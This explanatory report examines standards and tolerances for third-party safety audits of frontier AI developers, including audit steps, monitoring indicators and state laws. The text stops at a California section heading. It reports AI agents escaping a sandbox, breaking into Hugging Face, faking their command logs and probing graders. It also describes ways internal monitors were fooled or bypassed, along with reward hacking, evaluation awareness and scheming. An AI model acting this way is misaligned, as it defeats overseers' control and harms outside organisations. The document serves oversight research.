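# Standards and tolerances for third-party audits of frontier AI developers' safety measures

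## What a safety audit of an AI developer is

In a safety audit of an AI developer, an outside body checks the developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria and reports its conclusion to people who cannot check for themselves. The audits discussed here concern frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable at the time. These developers keep much about their systems confidential, sometimes for good reason, since a full account of a safety measure can help someone defeat it. Customers, insurers, investors and governments can take the developer's word or rely on someone who has seen the evidence, much as shareholders rely on financial auditors.

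In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed proposal for safety audits of AI developers and wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They counted a few early examples. In one, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. They placed that review at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR, so they have some stake in the demand for them.

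### Evaluation, verification and audit

Press reports and company announcements use these words more or less interchangeably. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between them, and the differences affect what a reader may conclude from each.

An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, though some evaluations look at a company's safety procedures instead. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a published figure for the computing power used to train a model. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims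 to give assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

A tester who gives a model fifty hacking tasks and counts the successes is running an evaluation. If the developer has already published a success rate and an outsider reruns the tasks to check it, the outsider is verifying a claim. An auditor could use both results as evidence, and would also check what the developer's own policy requires at that success rate and whether the developer did it.

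Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover standards as well as claims because a company chooses its own claims. A developer that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system" (their example) would pass any verification, but people would learn little from the result.

Not every outside test is an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, sorts third-party assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. Others test the same safety claims with different methods. A third group supplements the developer's staff, with outsiders designing specialised tests for which the company lacks the people or knowledge. This third kind of work can be valuable even if nobody judges the company. Goodfire, one of four organisations in a programme that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,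 announced in November 2026, seems to be doing work near the boundary between this kind and an audit. It will analyse models during training and publish what it finds, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers.

An audit has the same six parts whether its subject is a set of accounts or a safety practice:

| Part | Audit of accounts | Safety audit of an AI developer |
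|---|---|---|
| Auditor | An accounting firm | An outside evaluator, or several under one lead auditor |
| Audited company | The company that publishes the accounts | The frontier AI developer |
| Criteria | Accounting rules | Laws, technical standards, industry practice, the developer's own commitments |
| Evidence | Ledgers, bank confirmations, stock counts | Test results, system logs, board minutes, staff interviews |
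| Conclusion | The accounts are fair, or they are not | The developer meets the criteria or falls short, with any reservations |
| Reader | Shareholders and lenders | The board, regulators, insurers, customers, the public |

A criterion is a stated requirement that the auditor judges a practice against. An auditor without criteria can offer only an opinion, and a review that no one outside the company reads is closer to consulting. Brundage and colleagues also rule out a company's internal audit department as the auditor, even if it operates separately from the product teams.

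### Safeguards, safety frameworks and safety cases

Auditors of AI developers spend most of their time on three kinds of object.

A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit harm. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse when a member of the public asks for help breaking into a network. It might also run a program that monitors its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and alerts staff to suspicious actions, or require a second signature for a release.

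A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. In the two-stage process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer applies safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

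A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might start with the claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, then lay out the test results, assumptions and conditions that support the claim. A reviewer can find faults in such an argument without running any tests. For example, the conclusion may depend on an unproven assumption, or the developer may treat a failure to find evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum concedes that this kind of review is limited because documents describe the intended design, and the running system may differ.

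Developers' frameworks are an obvious source of criteria, since they contain the developers' own promises, but their wording can give an auditor little to test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects what three developers say about outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". It is hard to see what evidence would show that a company had broken such a promise.

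### From scoping to report

A hypothetical developer promises in its safety framework that a monitor reviews the actions of its internal AI agents and that staff investigate whatever the monitor flags. An audit of that promise, along the lines Brundage and colleagues recommend, would go roughly as follows.

1. The auditor and the developer sign a contract that sets the scope, the objectives and each side's responsibilities. Here they would settle which agents the audit covers, over which months, and which harmful actions count.
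2. The auditor writes down the criteria, and ideally also the tests and the measures of success, before seeing any results. Scientists call this pre-registration. It stops anyone from adjusting the question to suit the answer.
3. The developer opens its systems, documents and staff to the auditor, under terms that protect trade secrets and security.
4. The auditor gathers evidence. For the monitor this could mean reading logs, interviewing the people who handle alarms, and trying to get harmful actions past it.
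5. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and records the reasoning, in enough detail that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps.
6. The developer reads a draft and may correct factual errors or supply missing context. The auditor keeps its objections on record, and a dispute that the two cannot settle goes to some outside procedure such as arbitration.
7. The auditor reports. The report gives the scope with any exclusions and the reasons for them, the assurance level, the conclusion with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations for repair.

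The full report goes to the board and the responsible executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public may get a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and how.

The scope agreed at step 1 determines much of what a reader can learn from an audit. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors show how specific a scope can be. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months on one risk, that models might subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team is studying four questions: whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's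 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended. Neither scope would support a statement that OpenAI as a whole is safe. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so it can at least tell readers what the scope leaves out.

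Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet the wording of a commitment without fulfilling its purpose, and they want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected. That freedom conflicts somewhat with pre-registration, but auditors can probably pre-register their tests and still widen the inquiry if they report the planned tests separately from whatever else they examined.

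### Standards and tolerances

A shop scale illustrates the difference between a standard and a tolerance. The standard defines a kilogram, and the tolerance is how far the scale may be off before someone has to repair it. Suppose the tolerance is five grams. If an inspector puts a one-kilogram reference weight on the scale, a reading of 1,004 grams passes and a reading of 1,007 fails. A four-gram error is too small to matter when selling apples, but a pharmacist would want a tighter tolerance.

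In an audit, a tolerance is the largest difference between results, or between a result and a requirement, that people accept without further action. It can apply when two auditors examine the same monitor and report different figures, or when one figure falls slightly short of what the developer promised.

A standard and a tolerance are both harder to set for a safety practice than for a weight. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted set of audit criteria for frontier AI, and none with enough detail. They also found that existing regulation generally requires companies to have a safety policy but specifies little about its contents. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem with tests of dangerous capabilities. Because there are no shared technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, and their results are hard to compare. A tolerance for the difference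 between two auditors' results is meaningful only if both measured the same thing.

The inspector also starts with a weight that she knows to be one kilogram, but auditors have no developer whose true level of safety is already known, so they can't check their audit method in the same way.

An AI model is also harder to measure consistently than a bag of apples, which weighs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting the scale. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass. Companies can adapt too, by working towards whatever the auditor measures and neglecting the underlying harm. Even without adaptation, a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and small changes in wording can shift the result. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that each step from a single model to a full system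 to several interacting agents adds more sources of variation.

Finally, an AI's test results may not hold in other settings, whereas a kilogram weighed in a shop is still a kilogram in the kitchen. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, called it "very difficult" to make test results informative about other settings.

How much of this applies depends on the practice. An auditor can measure whether staff opened every alarm within a promised number of hours almost as precisely as a weight, provided the logs are accurate. It is much harder to determine whether the monitor would catch a capable agent that was trying to hide its actions, but this bears far more directly on harm. An audit that covered only what it could measure precisely might therefore leave out the questions most relevant to safety.

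### The two wrong verdicts

An auditor can err by passing a developer that doesn't meet the audit's criteria or by failing one that does. A developer can meet weak criteria and still cause a disaster, in which case the verdict was right and the criteria were at fault. The public tends not to make this distinction. Financial auditors have long struggled with what they call the expectations gap, the difference between the popular belief that a clean audit rules out fraud and the more limited job that auditors take on.

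When an auditor passes a deficient developer, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the audit. The standard example is the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Competitors can suffer as well. Brundage and colleagues note that after the 2008 contaminated baby formula scandal in China, consumers distrusted Chinese milk products in general for at least a decade. With frontier AI, those harmed could include organisations that never bought anything from the developer, if its agents break into their systems.

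If auditors fail a developer whose safety measures are sound, the developer is harmed first. It may face a public backlash, a fall in its share price or a delayed release, and its engineers spend time repairing something that worked. Its customers wait longer for a useful product. Where audits are voluntary, the mistake is also unfair because it leaves a company that agreed to an audit worse off than a rival that refused one.

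An auditor has more reason to avoid wrongly failing a company than wrongly passing one. A company that is wrongly failed knows it at once, has good reason to object and may be paying the auditor's fee. Brundage and colleagues mention the fear of being sued over an adverse finding made in good faith. The people endangered by a wrong pass usually learn of it only after the harm, if at all. These pressures probably make auditors lean towards passing companies, and Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing finds a bias towards conclusions that suit management when the auditor depends on the client for money.

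An auditor needs better evidence to reduce both the risk of passing what should fail and the risk of failing what should pass. With the same evidence, making one error rarer makes the other more common. For example, an inspector who rejects every scale that is more than one gram off protects shoppers well but sends many serviceable scales for repair. The right tolerance depends on how harmful each error would be, which is a judgment that no measurement can settle.

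### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal test bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues cite this as the most notable of several recent cases in which agents escaped a developer's controls. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that, NPR reports, includes work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and Illinois passed a law, SB 315, requiring large developers to commission an independent audit every year. California has since sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general alleges were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo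 Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outside researchers complained that the access was much narrower than the company had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

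## What an audit should measure

Because there are no accepted standards for these assessments, the auditor and the developer have to work out for themselves what counts as keeping a commitment. Nearly any monitor would satisfy the commitment "we monitor our internal AI agents for harmful behaviour", including one that staff switched on and never checked again.

### From a promise to a finding

Someone first has to turn the promise into a claim that could turn out to be false. The auditor then needs a criterion to judge the claim against and an indicator, which is the quantity or fact to observe. Evidence supplies the indicator's value, and the finding states how that value compares with the criterion. For an invented developer, the steps might look like this:

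| Step | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Promise | "We monitor our internal AI agents" |
| Claim | The monitor flags at least 90% of unauthorised actions by internal AI agents |
| Criterion | The 90% figure, with written definitions of its terms |
| Indicator | The share of planted incidents that the monitor flags |
| Evidence | The auditor feeds 200 planted incidents to the monitor and reads the alert log |
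| Finding | The monitor flagged 184 of the 200, or 92% |

A planted incident is a harmful action that the auditor stages so that they know the right answer. Whether a result of 184 out of 200 is enough to confirm a claim of 90% depends on the tolerance.

Much of the work in deciding what to measure is defining the terms. Suppose an agent issues fifty commands to copy a confidential database and the monitor flags only the last one. The monitor's detection rate is 2% if the audit counts commands and 100% if it counts incidents. In this example, an "action" is a complete attempt to do something the agent had no permission to do, however many commands it takes. The developer and the auditor also have to agree which agents count. The claim refers to all internal agents, including any that the monitor doesn't cover.

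An indicator should also specify the conditions of the test. In guidance on third-party evaluations from May 2026, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the surrounding software condensed earlier material and kept the relevant details available. A tester who omitted that feature would have understated the model's ability. Set-up also affects monitors. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that average catch rates rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could read the agent's reasoning. A catch rate therefore means little unless the auditor also reports what the monitor could read and how capable the agent was.

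Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well. Three of the assumptions they discuss apply to the hypothetical monitor: the auditor's list of unauthorised actions includes the ones that matter, the planted incidents resemble real ones, and the agent in the test tries as hard as a capable agent would. If any of these is false, the 92% is still an accurate count, but it is weaker evidence about the real risk.

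### Four questions about a safeguard

An auditor can ask whether a safeguard is well designed, whether it is in place, whether it operates every time, and whether it reduces harm. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the next. Financial auditors already ask the first three about a client's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve large payments.

| Question | Indicator for the monitor | Evidence | Invented result |
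|---|---|---|---|
| Is it well designed? | Share of planted incidents flagged, with the rate of false alarms | Design documents, attempts to fool the monitor | 92% flagged |
| Is it in place? | Share of agent activity covered | Test traffic in the live system, rules that decide what goes to the monitor | 95% covered |
| Does it operate every time? | Time from alert to human review | Alert queue, timestamps, records of outages and filter changes | 95% of alerts reviewed within four hours |
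| Does it reduce harm? | Share of reviewed alerts on which staff act | Incident records, drills that run from the agent's action to the staff's response | Staff act correctly on 90% |

The losses at each stage accumulate, even when each figure looks respectable. Suppose the agents make 1,000 unauthorised attempts, spread evenly over all their activity. The monitor covers 950 of them and flags 92% of those, or 874. It therefore flags about 87% of all unauthorised attempts, so the developer's claim of 90% is false even though the auditor's figure of 92% is correct. Staff review about 830 of the flagged attempts within four hours and act correctly on about 747, so roughly a quarter of the original 1,000 get no timely and correct response.

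The even spread is a generous assumption. If the 5% of activity outside the monitor's view contained 20% of the unauthorised attempts, the monitor would flag only about 74% of all attempts. This could easily happen if agents misbehave more where they are not monitored, or if the developer exempts its riskiest tests from monitoring.

Even with all these figures, the fourth question remains the hardest to answer. An agent can copy a database in minutes, so a correct response three hours later may prevent nothing. Charnock and colleagues note that monitoring often runs after the fact, so harmful actions may be complete before anyone reviews them. To find out whether a response would have prevented harm, the auditor would have to record when staff intervened in each drill and what the agent could have done by then.

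An auditor could also plant incidents in live agent traffic and follow each one to the end. This would test coverage, accuracy and review together, as Charnock and colleagues suggest embedded evaluators could do. The single result would be closer to what the developer claims, but it wouldn't show where incidents are missed, so the separate figures are still useful for fixing the system.

An audit should also measure a monitor's false-alarm rate alongside its catch rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch 100% of unauthorised actions. If agents complete a million harmless actions a month and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers receive a thousand false alarms a month. Real alarms may wait in the queue behind them, and reviewers may learn to dismiss alerts without reading them.

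METR's first embedded assessment found problems under two of these questions. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal agent monitors. Simple manipulative prompts reliably fooled them, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack, which is a design weakness. The system also missed every call to a subagent (a helper that an agent starts to do part of its work), so the monitor was not in place for that activity.

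Outsiders know less about daily operation. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the stages in which software summarises alerts and people review them. Anthropic also says it occasionally changes filters without measuring how many harmful actions the system then misses.

After a developer repairs a safeguard, auditors need to check again that it is in place and works. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, so readers have no outside evidence that they work.

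### Which risks, and which parts of the company

A monitor for internal agents addresses only a small part of what can go wrong at a developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse.** Someone uses an AI system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or a fraud.
- **Unintended system behaviour.** A system does something that neither its developer nor its users intended, such as permanently deleting critical files. They include loss of human control here, though some other classifications treat it separately.
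- **Information security.** Someone steals or tampers with a model, research or customer data.
- **Emergent social phenomena.** Harm grows out of people's interaction with AI, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on it.

To test the list, they went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every entry that involved a frontier AI system and caused very significant harm. They leave out broad changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, because they want auditors to focus on harms that can be linked to something a company did or failed to do.

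A developer's own policy is an incomplete source of audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues judge that company policies fully cover only information security and partly cover the other three categories on the list. An audit that checked only compliance with those policies would have the same gaps.

Within each category, they want the lead auditor to examine the company through three lenses. The models and systems lens covers the AI models and the filters, instructions and access controls around them, including the invented monitor. The computing hardware lens covers how much computing power the company has, how well it protects it and what it uses it for. Auditors can use hardware records to help check the monitor's coverage, since computing use that matches no known activity may come from agents that nobody is monitoring. The governance lens covers who makes safety decisions, how the company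 responds to incidents and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. It also helps an auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a coverage figure deserves more suspicion if the manager who reports it loses a bonus when it falls.

Few auditors could cover all of this at once. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, would start with three areas that bear on AI use inside the developer: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. They chose areas that matter for managing the risks, seem practical to assess soon and are hard to examine from outside. This is a reasonable place to begin, but it leaves out most misuse by the public and all of the social harms.

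### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can describe one part of a company correctly and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Later changes to a system's configuration are one cause, but the error can also be present when the auditor signs the finding.

An audit can be accurate but incomplete if it covers only a developer's best-behaved system. A developer runs many models at once, including unfinished versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not detected these failures, and the company suspended access to the model. An accurate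 audit of OpenAI's main public model could have missed these failures entirely.

Components that work safely on their own can also be unsafe in combination. At Anthropic, METR found that the monitor covered only traffic that another component labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing a single setting could alter the label and route an agent's activity around the monitor. An auditor who tested the labelling with ordinary traffic, and the monitor with correctly labelled traffic, might have passed both. METR found the weakness only when it asked what an agent could do to its own label.

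A company may also protect its internal systems poorly even though it protects its product well. Its public service might have strong passwords, usage limits and abuse detection while the stored model is more exposed. Brundage and colleagues say thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Someone who stole the model could run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

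Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, but admit this is hard in practice. They also note that auditors easily end up focusing on whatever is easiest to assess. Until auditors can examine a whole company, they could at least list in their reports the systems they did not examine and say whether any of these has wider permissions than the systems they did examine.

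### Testing a developer's specific claims

A narrower audit starts from the few claims on which a developer's safety argument depends. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify these claims and publish the results. Apollo applies this to scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo concentrates on models' attempts to subvert their controls, the subject of its pilot at OpenAI.

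Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence to continue safely. The pilot's four questions correspond to these claims, though OpenAI's description of the pilot, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, words some of them differently.

| Apollo Research, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026, in thezvi | What could falsify the claim |
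|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | The same | Training exercises that rewarded a model for evading controls |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert | Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A test in which the model subverts its controls |
| No model ever attempted subversion in internal use | The same in substance | One confirmed attempt |
| Subversive reasoning would be detected | Such reasoning would be detectable | A planted example that goes unnoticed |

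Two of the differences affect what the auditor has to show. A statement that tests did not elicit subversion is true even if the model would subvert its controls under other conditions. Reasoning may also be detectable in principle but go undetected because the monitor is off or nobody reads the alert. "Detectable" mainly concerns a safeguard's design, while "detected" also requires the safeguard to be in place and operating. Apollo used "detectable" in its own announcement of the pilot, so the wording may be deliberately limited to what six people can establish in four months.

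Final test scores would be poor evidence for the claim about training. Apollo Research's proposal for training-run assessments lists better sources, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks it trained on, its reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs.

An auditor who reads only a sample of the records can disprove the claim that no model ever attempted subversion by finding one example, but can never prove it. If an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no attempt, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one record in a thousand contains one (the usual bound is roughly three divided by the number of records read). In a company with a million records, that still allows up to about a thousand records containing attempts. The bound also assumes that the records are complete and that the auditor would recognise an attempt.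 An honest auditor would report the bound and these assumptions instead of declaring the claim verified.

Claim-based assessment gives the auditor precise claims to disprove, but the result depends on who chooses them. A post on thezvi objects that none of the four outside assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems true of the published scopes. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented embedded evaluators as key to that kind of check. Apollo's claims concern how models behave and whether anyone would notice. They don't establish whether managers followed the release policy, or whether containment would hold if an agent tried to escape.

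### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard test for any list of indicators because containment failed. Charnock and colleagues summarise the accounts by OpenAI and by METR, which investigated with Redwood Research. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on internal models inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models escaped through a vulnerable package proxy, a service that passes software packages to isolated machines. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on those evaluations, so they could not flag the escape.

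The investigators had planned two days on site and stayed for six. They used AI-assisted analysis, which cost about $400,000, to review roughly 1,300 transcripts of agent activity and 1.2 million message board entries. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because environments had reset or runs had ended early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had faked the record of their own commands.

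Judged by those facts, several reasonable indicators would probably have passed:

- **Total monitoring coverage.** OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic goes unmonitored. A gap that is tiny by volume can still contain the most dangerous work.
- **Catch rate on monitored activity.** Chain-of-thought monitors could have performed perfectly wherever they ran.
- **Time from alert to review.** If a monitor raises no alert, no review is late.
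- **Tests of the finished model.** Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the breach, which arose much earlier in development.

Other indicators might have exposed the weak isolation. Breaking down monitoring coverage by type of activity would have shown that the cybersecurity evaluations in question had no chain-of-thought monitoring. An auditor could have told a capable model to try to escape from the real sandbox and tested whether an agent that took over a supporting service, such as the package proxy, could reach the internet. A staged escape would have measured how long staff took to notice. Comparing the agents' logs with independent network records might have revealed missing or faked entries.

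These tests are easy to choose after the event. Beforehand, an escape test can miss a weakness because testers tend to look where they already suspect trouble. METR called the labelling flaw at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues, who recommend escape tests, knew of no embedded assessment that had tried out a review of agent security controls. The review of OpenAI's monitor came close to doing so. The Straits Times reports that the reviewers found a possible way for the company's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions.

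Coverage by type of activity is the indicator most likely to have helped in advance. To measure it, an auditor lists what agents do and checks which safeguards apply to each activity, without having to guess how an agent might escape. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements to include training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

### Are serious harms too rare to count?

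A sceptic could reply that breaches like this one are too rare to measure. A developer that had one serious incident last year and none this year may have improved or been lucky. Auditors would then turn to things they can count, such as policies, training certificates and signed forms, and their reports would show only that the developer keeps good records.

The objection is largely correct for serious harm, because an auditor cannot tell from one or two events whether the risk of catastrophe has changed. But harms usually have precursors that may be common enough to count, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, use of credentials an agent should not have, and alerts that nobody opened. If California's allegation of 80 incidents at OpenAI is even roughly accurate, there were many events to count that were less serious than the Hugging Face incident.

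Auditors can also plant incidents instead of waiting for them. Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model. One is to check whether the actual model can fool the tests. The other is to plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the tests find it. It also argues that the evidence for either is currently weak. Neither existing capability evaluations nor auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it, strongly support such claims of reliability.

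An example from Anthropic supports that caution. Charnock and colleagues describe a model called Hacker-Opus that sought high scores from its graders. It showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, yet Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment. The simulation revealed this tendency without anyone having to wait for a second breach. It also showed that a model can do well on a set of alignment tests and still show the behaviour that matters.

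Documents still have some use. A written rule that every new evaluation needs a monitor is evidence about design, and the launch records show whether staff followed it. But an auditor would be wrong to present the rule as evidence that the monitor works. If auditors stated which of the four questions each finding answers, readers could see how much of a report rested on documents.

### Will any fixed indicator be gamed?

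The hypothetical developer could improve the auditor's figures without improving safety. It could raise its catch rate by defining "unauthorised" so narrowly that only obvious cases remain. Staff could meet a four-hour limit by closing alerts unread. Coverage would rise if the company monitored large volumes of harmless activity and left the difficult systems unmonitored. This can happen without bad intent, because people with a target and little time tend to do whatever improves the figure.

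AI models may adapt as well. Researchers at OpenAI observed models reasoning at length about how they were being tested and graded, which made it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model said it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20% during one part of its training. They also report that a main motive of the agents in the Hugging Face breach was to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

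Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to protect the criteria against gaming. One way is to publish the criterion and keep the test items secret. The invented developer would know that it must flag 90% of unauthorised actions, but not which 200 incidents the auditor will plant or when. Auditors can also pair indicators so that gaming one worsens another. A developer that flags everything to raise its catch rate will get many more false alarms, and staff who close alerts without reading them will miss planted incidents.

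An auditor can also measure how far a result falls when someone tries to beat the safeguard. Anthropic tested the monitoring it uses during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The monitoring reliably detected about 90% of known examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without properly doing the task. Anthropic then had a model read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite detected hacks, and about 40% of the hacks tested fell below the severity threshold. The company considers this second condition unrealistically adversarial, and an agent in normal use probably would not see the monitor's reasoning. Readers still learn much more from both figures than from the first alone.

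Secret tests and new incidents in each audit reduce gaming, but secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, and new incidents make the results harder to compare with earlier ones. The auditor could reuse some incidents, but by the next audit the developer may have learned to catch exactly those.

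## Which rules and standards auditors work to today

Auditors need a requirement to compare their results with, and the rules in force in December 2026 seldom supply one. Illinois is the only US state that has passed a requirement for independent audits of frontier AI developers, and it doesn't take effect until 2028. California regulates who may audit AI systems but doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, doesn't require independent audits either, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. For now, audits depend on contracts and on voluntary promises such as the White House accord of September 2026.

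In the table, "none reported" means that public descriptions of the measure mention no such rule.

| Instrument | Who undergoes an audit | Criteria | How often | Auditor | Rule on agreement between auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The law's own duties, including the developer's published framework | Every year from 2028 | A third party that the developer hires | None |
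| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to | State laws that apply to the system | No schedule | Registered auditors from 2029 | None reported |
| California's November 2026 proposal | Major developers of advanced models | Baseline standards set by the state | Throughout training, development and deployment | Licensed verifiers, perhaps assigned by the state | None reported |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | The company's own controls | No interval | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | None |

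### Illinois and "substantial" compliance

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A company that meets this definition later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

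The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The last topic expressly includes the risk that a model gets around oversight, so it would cover the invented developer's monitor.

For most of these topics, though, a developer only has to describe its own approach. Lawmakers have not set a minimum catch rate for monitors or listed safeguards that every developer must have. The auditor's criteria will therefore come largely from the developer's document, which may be no more specific than a promise to monitor internal agents.

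A developer has a reason to keep its promises vague. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that promises to reach 90% on some measure and reaches 87% risks a fine, which it could largely avoid by promising only to monitor "as appropriate". The state's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance probably doesn't change this incentive much.

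The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any "material deviations". The Illinois General Assembly did not define either phrase, but they serve as a tolerance because they let a developer fall somewhat short without failing.

In the invented case, the monitor flags about 87% of all unauthorised actions, against a promised 90%. One auditor might call the three-point shortfall substantial compliance, while another might find a material deviation because the agents with the widest permissions are among those the monitor doesn't cover. The same evidence and wording would support either verdict. SB 315 contains no numerical tolerance and no procedure for reconciling auditors who disagree.

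The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are established professional rules on planning, evidence and reporting. A safety auditor could borrow much from these rules, but while they can require sufficient evidence, they can't specify how many incidents to plant when testing a monitor or how hard those incidents should be to detect.

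SB 315 gives outsiders some means of comparing auditors. Each report must describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, and the developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact that copy to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If two auditors reach different conclusions about similar monitors, readers may be able to see whether they ran similar tests, depending on how much is redacted.

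### California's laws and its November proposal

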